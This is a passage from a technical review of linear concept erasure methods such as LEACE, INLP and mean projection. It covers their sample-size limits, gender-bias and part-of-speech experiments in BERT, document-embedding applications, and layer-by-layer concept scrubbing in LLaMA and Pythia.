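The paper treats these AUROCs as rough upper limits because a real reader has to learn the direction of the gap from data. By the same arithmetic, a reader trained on 10,000 new erased points per class would reach about 0.58 instead of 0.61, and one trained on 1,000 per class about 0.53. The paper's experiments on celebrity photographs are consistent with this. The erasers were fitted on about 93,000 images, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.55 if half the faces have the attribute and 0.62 if one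 in twenty does. On held-out faces, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 across four image models.

DetoxAI, a toolkit for removing bias from neural networks, uses the authors' `LeaceEraser` and fits it on 15,000 examples by default. With two equally common classes and 768 dimensions, the limit is then about 0.63. The 4.2 million tokens in *LEACE* give much smaller gaps for common tags. However, tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 4.2 million.

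If the data to protect are a fixed set with known labels, fitting the eraser on that set makes the class means equal there. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested this on chest X-rays, removing signs of a chest tube separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. Among patients without a collapsed lung, only about 100 fitting images showed a tube, and a logistic probe for the tube reached an AUROC of 0.65 on new patients. Fitting the eraser on the embeddings to be released lowered the AUROC to 0.50.

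### Different data and imperfect labels

More data from the same distribution doesn't help if the deployment data come from a different one. A change in class proportions is harmless, because the columns of Σ_XZ span the differences between class means whatever the proportions, but a change in the class means can make the erasure incomplete.

Suppose one whitened coordinate encodes gender and another encodes profession. In the fitting data, men and women differ by 1 in the first coordinate and, because they tend to have different jobs, by 0.8 in the second. An eraser fitted to remove gender from this data removes the direction (1, 0.8). If men and women have the same mix of jobs in deployment, they differ by (1, 0), and erasure leaves a gap of 0.62 between them. Belrose and colleagues reduced this risk by fitting each language model's eraser on a sample from that model's pretraining distribution,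 or a replication of it.

Label errors can cause a similar tilt. Those texts had no part-of-speech tags, so Belrose and colleagues generated them with spaCy, a language-processing library. Random errors shrink the measured difference without tilting it, so sampling error matters more. With 10% of the labels wrong in each of two equal classes, the remaining gap is 1.25 times as large, and compensating takes about 1.6 times as much data. But if the errors depend on something the representation encodes, such as the topic of a text, the measured difference tilts towards that feature. The eraser then removes some of the feature and leaves some of the concept. If the tagger never distinguishes two classes, such as nouns and proper nouns, the eraser leaves the difference between them in place.

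For its chest X-ray experiment, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used a dataset in which experts had marked the tubes on the images, rather than larger public collections whose labels come from radiology reports. Hand labels are worth the effort when an automatic labeller's mistakes are likely to follow a pattern.

### Choices when fitting

- Exact LEACE makes the smallest edit when the sample is much larger than the number of dimensions and the deployment data resemble it.
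- Shrinkage or an eigenvalue floor is the safer default. Either keeps the class means equal on the fitting data and limits the damage from unusual inputs, in exchange for a somewhat larger edit.
- Orthogonal projection suits very small samples, since it doesn't need Σ_XX at all.
- 64-bit statistics cost one extra temporary matrix of 67 MB at a width of 4,096, and they prevent most rounding problems. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used them throughout.
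- Extra examples of the rarest class reduce the remaining gap more than the same number of examples of a common one.
- Machine-made labels make millions of examples affordable. A small hand-labelled sample can show whether their errors are random.

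## Erasing a concept at one layer: gender and grammar in BERT

The simplest way to use a fitted eraser is to apply it at one layer, leave the rest of the network unchanged and measure the effect. *LEACE* did this in two experiments with BERT. One removed gender from the vectors that a profession classifier uses, and the other removed part-of-speech information to test whether BERT relies on it to predict words. BERT was already five years old in 2023, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. Other researchers have since repeated both experiments, and their results support some of the 2023 conclusions better than others.

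### Gender in short biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected the biographies from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. A classifier predicts the occupation from everything after the first sentence. The researchers inferred gender from the pronouns, and they acknowledge that allowing only two genders is a simplification. The dataset is still a common benchmark for erasure. *MUtE* (2026), for example, uses a version that keeps about 98% of it.

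The measure of bias is the gap in true positive rates, which for each occupation is the percentage of women the classifier identifies correctly minus the percentage of men. Such gaps can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose 15 of 100 surgeons are women, and a recruiter's classifier recognises 70% of the men but only 50% of the women. Women then make up 11% of the surgeons it recognises, down from 15%. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that an underrepresented gender's share always falls when its true positive rate is lower.

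They first tried deleting first names and words such as *she* and *Mr* from the text. The gaps shrank, but their correlation with the share of women in each occupation fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74 across three ways of representing the text. Other words in a biography also carry information about gender, which is a reason to edit the vector rather than the text.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues ran each biography through a frozen BERT and kept one vector from the last layer. Gender has two values in this dataset, so the eraser removes one direction out of 768. Afterwards, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, which is about 54% because 53.7% of the biographies describe men, according to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026). RLACE brought accuracy close to chance with a small edit but took about a hundred times as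 long as LEACE. INLP did not bring accuracy close to chance.

The effect on predicting professions depended on whether the researchers retrained the classifier:

| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Edited vectors, classifier unchanged | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Edited vectors, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The gap in the table is the root mean square over all professions, so large gaps count for more and the direction of a gap doesn't matter. With the unchanged classifier, the correlation between the gap and the share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Erasure lowered accuracy by two points and greatly reduced bias, but refitting the classifier reversed about two thirds of the reduction in bias.

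Refitting changed only the classifier's weights. The edited vectors stayed the same, so gender did not become linearly readable again. Fitting a linear classifier to the edited vectors is equivalent to fitting one to the original vectors with the weights for every profession restricted to be at right angles to δ, the difference between the average vectors of men and women. (The score w·Px equals (Pᵀw)·x, and Pᵀw·δ = w·Pδ = 0.) The unchanged classifier also satisfies this restriction once the eraser is in place. Refitting picks, from all the weights that satisfy it, the ones that predict professions best, without penalising a gap in true positive rates.

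The restriction gives men and women the same average score for each profession, but a fair classifier in the sense of *Bias in Bios* treats men and women alike *within* each profession. The goals conflict when the professions have different proportions of women. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, everyone else is a surgeon, and the "nurse" score is 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon. Women then average 0.8 and men 0.2. To equalise the averages while keeping information about profession, an eraser has to lower women's scores relative to men's, so female nurses score below male nurses.

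In the biographies, the original bias ran the other way, with higher recognition rates for women in professions where women are common. Lowering their scores therefore reduced the gap at first, but the shift can continue past zero and reverse the gap. The root mean square does not show the gap's direction, and *LEACE* gives no correlation for the refitted classifier, so that classifier's gap of 0.158 could be a weaker form of the old bias, a new bias in the opposite direction, or a mixture. Anyone who plans to retrain a classifier on erased vectors should measure the gap after retraining.

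Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) later repeated the experiment in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* and found the same pattern with smaller effects. They used all 28 professions and a BERT that they had first fine-tuned to predict profession. The table gives their averages over three runs, with accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points. SAL is the orthogonal eraser from Shao and colleagues.

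| Eraser | Accuracy, unchanged | Gap, unchanged | Accuracy, refitted | Gap, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31 | 14.20 | 81.55 | 14.24 |
| SAL | 78.35 | 13.26 | 81.47 | 12.90 |
| LEACE | 81.07 | 12.12 | 81.62 | 13.13 |

With the classifier unchanged, LEACE reduced the gap by 15%, compared with 58% in the 2023 study. After refitting the classifier, the reduction was about 8%. The two studies used different embeddings, and the later one describes its gap only as the difference between the rates for men and women, so we can't compare the reductions exactly. Still, the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how much fairer LEACE would make a new system.

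The repeat confirms that a small edit matters for a frozen classifier. SAL lowered the unchanged classifier's accuracy by about three points and LEACE lowered it by a quarter of a point, but after refitting the two were indistinguishable. Holsteg and colleagues explained this by proving that two projections with the same kernel lead to identical refitted predictions, provided that the classifier is linear, the training uses no regularisation and the loss has a unique minimum. This is because the kernel alone determines which weights the restriction allows. Their own classifiers did use regularisation, but the differences were still within the noise.

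### Amnesic probing and its controls

Amnesic probing erases a concept and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Almost any edit makes them somewhat worse, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls.

The *information control* removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this does as much damage as removing the concept, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the concept.

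The *selectivity control* restores the concept to test whether the eraser removed anything else. The researchers attach a learned 32-number code for the correct label to each edited vector and fine-tune the layer that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label can account for the damage; otherwise, the eraser also removed something else.

They ran these tests in two settings. In the unmasked setting, the word BERT has to predict is visible in the input, and accuracy starts at about 94%. In the masked setting, a placeholder hides the word, and accuracy starts at about 57%. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags in the masked setting mostly hurt BERT's ability to predict function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as *the*, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. This makes sense because knowing that a word is a conjunction leaves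 only a handful of options, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. In the sentences they inspected, BERT replaced *and*, *of* and *a* with *rotate*, *say* and *final*.

*LEACE* repeated the unmasked test with 18 coarse part-of-speech tags, erasing them from one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds of 18 each, while LEACE removed 17. Even after INLP, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 of BERT's 12, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues concluded that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, and that INLP's result is hard to interpret because INLP removes so much else.

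The LEACE paper's experiment doesn't fully isolate the choice of eraser, because its random baseline removed 18 directions, which is a fair match for LEACE but not for INLP, which removed 360. Elazar and colleagues matched the baseline to INLP and, after subtracting it, also found the largest effect at layer 11, a loss of 41 points. With a baseline of the right size, both methods therefore show the largest effect in unmasked BERT at layer 11. In the masked setting, Elazar and colleagues found that layer 12 and the layers around layer 3 mattered most, so the conclusion about layer 11 doesn't extend to the task BERT was trained on.

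A small effect at an early layer also doesn't prove that BERT makes no use of grammar there. Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse tags at one layer of unmasked BERT and then trained new probes on the layers after it. The probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy when the erasure was at one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points when it was further up. Linear erasure leaves nonlinear information in place, and the remaining layers can turn some of it back into a linear form. Preventing this requires an eraser at every layer, which concept scrubbing provides.

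### A fuller comparison of three erasers

The 2023 experiment left out the selectivity control and did not test mean projection. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer ran the whole procedure with INLP, mean projection and LEACE in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). They removed three kinds of label from BERT: 41 grammatical relations (such as whether a word is the subject of its sentence), 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags and 12 coarse ones. The table shows word-prediction accuracy in the unmasked setting, which was 94.12% before any edit.

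| Edit | Grammatical relations | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.6 | 72.95 |
| Random, matched to INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random, matched to mean projection | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random, matched to LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

INLP fails the information control for grammatical relations and fine tags, where removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. The cause is the number of directions removed. For the fine tags, INLP removed 765 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, and removing that many at random leaves almost nothing to predict words from. INLP passes for the coarse tags, where it removed only 240.

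The control may have been even harsher than INLP. On the test data, the original vectors spanned 739 dimensions, and INLP removed 617 of them, leaving about 122. Removing 765 random directions leaves three. The researchers matched the two edits by the number of directions INLP had counted, many of which must have overlapped. Because both edits destroy nearly everything, INLP's apparent advantage over random removal doesn't show whether grammar is important.

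The original study had reached the opposite conclusion on the fine tags, with an accuracy of 12.31% after INLP and 56.47% after random removal. It had removed 585 directions in 13 rounds of 45. The replication needed 17 rounds, and the four extra rounds were enough to reverse the result of the control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to random factors in INLP's training, such as the initial weights.

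LEACE and mean projection passed the information control for all three kinds of label. Removing the fine tags with LEACE lowered accuracy by 23 points, while removing 45 random directions lowered it by 0.1. This is good evidence that BERT uses the tags, but the control is easy to pass, because random directions carry an average share of the vectors' variation and directions that separate the tags may carry much more. The random edit was smaller than the LEACE edit. Cosine similarity between original and edited vectors (1 means they point the same way) was 0.99 after the random edit and 0.95 after LEACE. A stricter control would remove random directions that carry the same variance as the real ones, as Jin and colleagues do in some of their experiments on video models.

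In the selectivity control, adding the correct fine tags and retraining raised accuracy to 96.83% after LEACE, 96.81% after mean projection and 92.23% after INLP. The first two exceed the original 94.12%, but Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to the unedited vectors and retraining also raised accuracy, by 3 to 4 points. Compared with that higher baseline, LEACE and mean projection recovered nearly all the accuracy, while INLP did not.

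LEACE and mean projection score almost identically because both erasers have the same kernel, the span of the differences between class means. By the theorem of Holsteg and colleagues, a linear layer retrained after either eraser should then make the same predictions. The selectivity control can therefore show that INLP removes too many directions, but not which of two erasers with the same kernel disturbs a frozen model less.

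Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also measured the damage for each type of word. LEACE lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points and left accuracy on nouns almost unchanged, while INLP also lowered accuracy on nouns by 16 points. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 34 determiners and 117 nouns, so small differences don't mean much. Their other results come from a single run on one model, though they report that several runs gave similar results.

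### Mean projection first?

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection, because it is more efficient, and adding LEACE when the controls raise doubts. This is reasonable if the question is only whether BERT uses a concept at all, since both methods led to the same answer every time.

Mean projection is a worse choice than LEACE for measuring *how much* BERT uses a concept. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 14.6 points with mean projection and by 7.3 points with LEACE. For the coarse tags the losses were 7.3 and 3.9 points, and for the fine tags 28.7 and 23.2. In the masked setting, mean projection also did more damage for all three kinds of label. The two erasers leave the same linear information behind, so the extra loss comes from how the frozen layer responds to the larger edit. Using only mean projection would have overestimated the importance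 of grammatical relations by a factor of two.

Mean projection also saves little computation over LEACE, which needs the covariance of the vectors. For BERT, that takes about 590,000 multiplications per token, or about 650 billion for the 1.1 million training tokens in this study. A laptop's graphics card can do that in seconds, whereas the selectivity control took 8 to 12 hours for each case on the researchers' laptop. Both LEACE and mean projection guarantee linear guardedness, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe mean projection as heuristic.

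Unless the sample is very small, the main result should therefore come from LEACE. Running mean projection as well shows how sensitive that result is to the size of the edit.

### What the number of erased directions means

Jin and colleagues proved that the number of steps an iterative eraser takes is not a property of the concept, because it can change when the same information is written in different coordinates. INLP's 360 directions therefore don't show that BERT spreads grammar over hundreds of dimensions.

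Their construction starts with two independent numbers, S and N, drawn from a bell curve with variance one. The label is the sign of S. Compare two representations:

- In (S, N), the best least-squares probe uses only the first coordinate. Projecting that direction away leaves N, which has no relation to the label, so the process stops after one step.
- In (S + N, N), the best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers S. Projecting that direction away leaves the sum of the two coordinates, S + 2N. This still contains S, and a linear probe can explain 13% of the label's variance from it, so the process needs a second step, after which nothing is left.

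Adding or subtracting one coordinate converts either representation into the other, so both hold the same information, and in both the label depends on a single number. But the count is one for the first and two for the second. Jin and colleagues proved that the same happens for any nonzero amount of mixing, including when the probe has a ridge penalty on its weights. LEACE needs one step for either representation. For the second, it replaces S + N with its best prediction from N, which is N itself, and the output (N, N) has no information about the label.

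The effect also appears with probes trained in the usual way. Jin and colleagues generated 4,000 examples whose target was a position on a circle, given by two coordinates. Without mixing, the process accepted one round of erasure in all 20 runs. With mixing like that in the second representation, it accepted an average of 5.75 rounds, even with a limit of eight rounds per run.

They then tested features from V-JEPA2, a video model, with a probe for whether a hand is touching an object. Reversible changes of coordinates left the probe's initial AUROC at 0.822. After ten erasure steps, new probes averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the altered ones.

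Jin and colleagues note that this doesn't invalidate INLP as an eraser, since its output still guards the concept in the coordinates in which it ran. They also proved that the whole sequence of edits is stable if the procedure measures right angles by the data's exact covariance instead of by ordinary geometry, and also adapts the probe's penalty to the coordinates. But the count obtained with ordinary geometry can't show how many dimensions a model devotes to a concept.

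The 360 directions reported in *LEACE* are the product of 20 rounds and 18 tags, and the researchers chose the number of rounds. In the masked setting, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recorded 900 directions for the fine tags, more than the 768 entries in the vector. LEACE's count of 17 is stable because an invertible change of coordinates doesn't alter the rank of Σ_XZ. But it reflects only the number of tags, not the number of dimensions BERT uses to represent grammar.

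### Source and language in document embeddings

More recent work has applied single-layer erasure to embedding models, which turn each document into one vector for searching or grouping documents by meaning. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) noticed that documents from the same source or in the same language tend to have similar vectors, whatever they are about. For example, clustering a mix of senators' tweets and bill summaries may separate the tweets from the summaries instead of grouping both by topic.

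LEACE suits this problem well. The average squared distance between random documents from two sources is the sum of the variances within each source plus the squared distance between the sources' means, and erasing the source removes that last term. Linear guardedness gave a weaker guarantee for the profession classifier, whose decisions depend on more than averages.

Fan and colleagues fitted the eraser on the documents they wanted to compare, with the source or language as the label, and tested ten embedding models. They first grouped newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders into 21 clusters, one for each policy topic, and measured purity, the extent to which each cluster contains a single topic. For bills and newspapers, erasure raised the purity of the clusters from MiniLM, a small model, from 0.346 to 0.507. Purity rose for all ten models on every combination of sources,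 though some gains were tiny, such as 0.289 to 0.290 for one model on orders and newspapers.

The second set of tests used pairs of documents about the same event, such as summaries of one Swiss court decision in German and Italian. The researchers used each document as a query and measured the share of queries whose nearest neighbour, in a pool of about 3,800, was the matching document. For the multilingual model E5-large, this share rose from 0.175 to 0.826 after they erased the language. For MiniLM it rose only from 0.003 to 0.023, since erasure can remove an offset between languages but can't add shared meaning that the embeddings lack.

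The gains were largest where the unwanted signal was strongest. Across the paired datasets, the improvement correlated at 0.79 with the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the vectors vary most. In the German and French summaries, that component separated the two languages almost perfectly. Deleting the component also helped, but less consistently, and it substantially worsened results on outside benchmarks.

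LEACE did not have that side effect. Fan and colleagues took two erasers, one fitted on bills and newspapers and one on legal summaries, and applied them to two models' embeddings for unrelated search and similarity tasks. Average performance stayed about the same. Each eraser changed only one direction in vectors with hundreds of entries, so these results don't show that erasing a concept with many classes would be equally harmless.

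The method also has limits. It needs a label for every document, and retrieval did not improve when the researchers tried to erase the source of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each. They cite an earlier study by Huang and colleagues in which erasing language with LEACE gave mixed results on multilingual search. They suggest that erasure may help less when matching a short query to a long document than when matching two documents.

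Their mathematical justification assumes that a document's topic is uncorrelated with its source. This is often false in real collections, and the eraser then removes some topic information along with the source information.

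## Concept scrubbing: erasing a concept at every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer does not ensure that it stays erased at later layers. After Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech in BERT, new probes on later layers recovered much of it. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, found an even faster recovery in AION-1, a model that estimates the properties of galaxies from images and brightness measurements. They used LEACE to remove how widely a galaxy's light is spread from the output of the first of the model's 12 blocks. The R² of a linear probe for this quantity fell from 0.903 to 0. One attention step later it was 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

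Part of the explanation may be that they fitted the eraser on the average of each galaxy's tokens and then applied it to every token, so the guarantee covers the average but not the individual tokens. Suppose one token's value rises with the spread of the light and another's falls by the same amount. Their average is constant, but an attention head that gives the first token more weight brings the concept back. Something similar can happen in a language model even if the eraser is fitted token by token, because the vectors of neighbouring words also contain information about a word's part of speech. Zhang and colleagues add that their probes can't show whether the model recomputed the erased information or formed a different version of it.

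Later layers can also bring a concept back because they are nonlinear. Suppose a layer's state has two coordinates, (a, b), and takes four equally likely values: (1, 2) and (1, −2) for the plus class, and (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) for the minus class. The class means differ only in a, and a is uncorrelated with b, so LEACE sets a to zero. Both classes now have mean (0, 0), but b is still 2 or −2 in the plus class and 1 or −1 in the minus class. If the next layer outputs (a, |b|), which a few ordinary units can compute, the second coordinate is 2 for the plus class and 1 for the minus class, and a linear probe can classify every point correctly.

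Concept scrubbing applies an eraser at every layer. Belrose and colleagues argue that this was not feasible with INLP, because INLP removes so many directions that using it at several layers turns a language model's output into gibberish.

### Why the erasers have to be fitted in order

The simplest method, running the original model once to fit an eraser at each layer and then switching them all on together, can fail because each eraser changes the states that later ones receive. In the example above, the original model's second-layer state is (1, 2) for the plus class and (−1, 1) for the minus class, so an eraser fitted there removes the direction (2, 1). Once the first eraser is on, the classes differ in the direction (0, 1) instead.

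| State at the second layer | Plus class | Minus class |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| After erasing at the first layer | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Same, plus an eraser fitted on the original model | (−0.2, 1.9) | (0.2, 1.1) |
| Same, plus an eraser fitted on the altered states | (0, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) |

The eraser fitted on the original model only shortens the distance between the classes from 1 to 0.89, and a linear probe still separates them perfectly. The algorithm in *LEACE* avoids this by fitting each eraser on states that all the earlier erasers have already changed:

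1. Run the labelled text through the embedding layer to get a state for every token, H₁.
2. Fit an eraser on H₁ and the labels.
3. Replace every state in H₁ with its edited version.
4. Run the first block on the edited states, which gives H₂.
5. Fit an eraser on H₂, apply it, run the second block, and continue in this way to the last block.
6. Save the list of erasers. On new text, the model applies each one at its own layer during an ordinary forward pass.

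Each eraser is valid only when all the earlier ones are active, so changing the regularisation at layer 3 requires refitting the erasers from layer 4 onwards. One run can erase two concepts if Z contains both sets of label columns, because each eraser zeroes the cross-covariance between the representation and every column of Z.

### Where the edit goes

Belrose and colleagues edit the input to each transformer block just after normalisation. The order matters because normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its own size, a nonlinear operation that can give two classes different means even if their means were equal before. The block's attention computes its queries, keys and values as linear functions of the edited vector, so these are linearly guarded too. The attention weights are not, because they depend on products of queries and keys.

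The pseudocode writes the edit as a change to the whole state, which hides a detail that anyone implementing it has to settle. In the usual design, which LLaMA follows, each block adds its results to a running total called the residual stream:

x ← x + Attention(Norm₁(x)), then x ← x + MLP(Norm₂(x)),

where the MLP is a small feed-forward network. Norm₁(x) is a copy that only attention reads. If we edit this copy, the residual stream keeps the concept and carries it past the eraser to the next block. Every block then needs its own eraser even if no layer ever recomputes anything. A probe on the residual stream would also still find the concept, so the probe has to read the vectors at the point of the edit.

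An eraser at the start of the block doesn't protect the MLP either, because attention adds its output to the state before the MLP reads it. In AION-1, attention restored the concept. The guarantee would hold for the MLP's input if a second eraser were fitted after Norm₂. The final layer, which turns the last state into word scores, would also need its own eraser, because the algorithm stops fitting at the input to the last block.

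### Storage and computing time

The algorithm is fast if it stores the states of all tokens between layers, since each block then runs once. In the language model experiments, this took up to 500 GB of memory or disk. The alternative is to store nothing and run the text from the beginning for every layer, applying the erasers found so far. Fitting at layer 10 then takes nine block runs, and fitting at layer 32 takes 31. For a model with 32 blocks, such as LLaMA 7B, the total is 0 + 1 + … + 31 = 496 block runs per token instead of 31. That is about 16 ordinary forward passes over the fitting text, which was only 4.2 million tokens long, so recomputing is a sensible choice for a model of this size. The extra computation relative to storing grows with the number of layers.

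The 32 finished erasers take only about 18 MB and add less than 0.1% to the multiplications in a forward pass.

### Activations that grow out of control

In early scrubbing runs, LEACE sometimes caused activations at particular layers of some models to grow until the output was no longer a valid number. This never happened with SAL, the orthogonal eraser of Shao and colleagues, although SAL did more harm on average. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to LEACE's oblique projections, which, unlike orthogonal ones, can lengthen vectors. This growth can build up with an eraser at every layer.

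Their remedy keeps track of the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, or tr(Σ_XX). After the edit it is tr(PΣ_XXPᵀ). If this is larger than before, they replace P with a mixture

P′ = αP + (1 − α)P⊥,

where P⊥ is the orthogonal projection that erases the same concept, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The mixture still guards the concept, because

P′Σ_XZ = αPΣ_XZ + (1 − α)P⊥Σ_XZ = 0.

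Any weighted sum of matrices that meet the condition also meets it, so the valid matrices form a linear space.

To find α, write D = P − P⊥. The total variance after the mixed edit is

tr(P⊥Σ_XXP⊥) + 2α·tr(P⊥Σ_XXDᵀ) + α²·tr(DΣ_XXDᵀ),

and setting this equal to tr(Σ_XX) gives a quadratic equation. At α = 0 the total is no larger than the original, because P⊥ only removes variance. At α = 1 it is too large, which is why we are mixing at all. The curve bends upwards, so it crosses the original value exactly once on the way.

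The equation becomes simpler if we again split the representation into T, the part along the columns of Σ_XZ, and V, the rest. The orthogonal projection replaces T with its mean, and LEACE replaces it with T̂, its best linear prediction from V. Mixing the two shrinks the prediction towards the mean by the factor α, so the total variance is Var(V) + α²Var(T̂). The original was Var(V) + Var(T), which gives

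α = √(Var(T) / Var(T̂)).

If T has variance 1 and the prediction has variance 4, the prediction has to shrink by half.

However, a least-squares prediction can't vary more than the quantity it predicts. For exact LEACE, Var(T̂) therefore never exceeds Var(T) on the fitting data, and the total variance can't grow. If the check finds growth, P isn't the exact LEACE matrix for that covariance, most likely because of rounding errors or directions that barely vary. Belrose and colleagues found that the mixture solved the problem in practice, and it takes little compute. But the check measures growth only on the fitting data, so it can miss an eraser that works well there and badly on unusual new inputs. Shrinkage and 64-bit statistics address the cause more directly.

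The mixture's edit is also claimed to be never larger than that of P⊥. This holds if P's edit is no larger than that of P⊥, as it is for exact LEACE, but a P corrupted by rounding errors may not meet this condition.

### Part of speech in LLaMA and Pythia

Belrose and colleagues used scrubbing to measure how much language models depend on part of speech. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA (2023) and four sizes of EleutherAI's Pythia. For each model, they fitted the erasers on 2²² automatically tagged tokens and measured the loss on another 2²². They also scrubbed with SAL. As a control, they projected away a random subspace at every layer, with as many dimensions as the erased one, and drew a new subspace for each batch of text.

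The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The unigram model in the last row ignores context and gives each token its overall frequency as its probability.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
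| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Unigram model | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

If a token averages four bytes, scrubbing lowers the probability that LLaMA 7B typically gives to the correct next token from about 1 in 7 to about 1 in 120. Scrubbing removes between 47% and 59% of the LLaMA models' advantage over the unigram model, and this share rises with model size.

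Belrose and colleagues concluded that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance, much as mean projection did in BERT. But LEACE may overestimate it too.

### How much of the damage is lost grammar

The Pythia results are hard to explain by missing grammatical information alone. After scrubbing, Pythia 6.9B has a loss of 3.57, worse than the unigram model's 2.66, and the 160M and 12B models are also worse than unigram. A model with no information about the context could still match the unigram model by always predicting the overall token frequencies. A higher loss means the model is making confident wrong predictions, as a frozen network may do when its inputs no longer resemble its training inputs.

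LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B are about the same size and have similar losses before the edit, although on different text. Scrubbing adds 1.04 bits per byte to LLaMA's loss and 2.93 to Pythia's. Pythia is unlikely to depend on grammar nearly three times as much as LLaMA. Its later layers are probably disrupted more by edited inputs, and the same effect may account for some of LLaMA's smaller increase.

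The random control was supposed to measure this kind of damage, but it is too weak, like the one in the BERT experiments. A random subspace of 17 dimensions out of 4,096 carries only 0.4% of the variance on average. The control's only sizeable effect, 0.09 bits, was in Pythia 160M, where 17 directions are 2.2% of the 768 dimensions. The control also removes the same subspace at every layer, whereas LEACE fits new directions at each layer, up to 544 over 32 layers.

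For AION-1, Zhang and colleagues used a different control, the same kind of eraser fit to shuffled labels. The true eraser lowered the R² of a probe for redshift (a stand-in for a galaxy's distance) at the end of the encoder by 0.054, and the shuffled-label eraser lowered it by 0.011. The control is oblique like LEACE, but its edit is still small, on average no larger than a random projection's, because whitening makes every direction equally likely for shuffled labels. For scrubbing, a control matched to the size of LEACE's edit would also need different random directions at each layer.

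The comparison with SAL is also flawed, because the version of SAL in this experiment left out the shift that keeps the mean in place. That omission alone can do a lot of harm if the activations have a large mean along the erased directions, so the gap of 0.60 to 1.51 bits between LEACE and SAL doesn't show how much the oblique projection helps. An orthogonal projection about the mean would have been a fairer comparison.

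The smallest squared change also doesn't guarantee the smallest change in what the network does. LEACE's edit is the smallest under every inner-product norm, and *LEACE* suggests that such a norm can approximate other measures of divergence locally. But the theorem uses one norm for all inputs, while a network can be more sensitive at some inputs than at others. Suppose a coordinate is 1 or −1 equally often and encodes nothing but the concept, so an affine eraser has to replace it with a constant. If squared errors matter nine times as much when the coordinate is 1, the best constant is 0.8, with an average weighted error of 1.8. LEACE uses the mean, 0, which gives an error of 5. Scrubbing also chooses the smallest edit one layer at a time, and a slightly larger edit early on might have allowed smaller edits at later layers.

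On the other hand, even a clean linear edit could underestimate how much the models rely on part of speech, because they may still use nonlinear traces of it. The experiment shows that the directions separating parts of speech matter much more to these models than arbitrary directions do, but it doesn't give a trustworthy figure for how much they matter.

### Narrower concepts and newer models

LLaMA and Pythia date from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech, with checks on whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Little of this has been done, and there appear to be no published scrubbing results for large language models from 2025 or 2026.

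*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) is the closest follow-up. Kumon and Yanaka trained small transformers, with three encoder and three decoder layers, to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects. They also searched each trained model for a subnetwork (a subset of its weights) that handled the new sentences better. When translating sentences with modified indirect objects into Japanese, the full model got 47.0% exactly right and the subnetwork got 91.4%.

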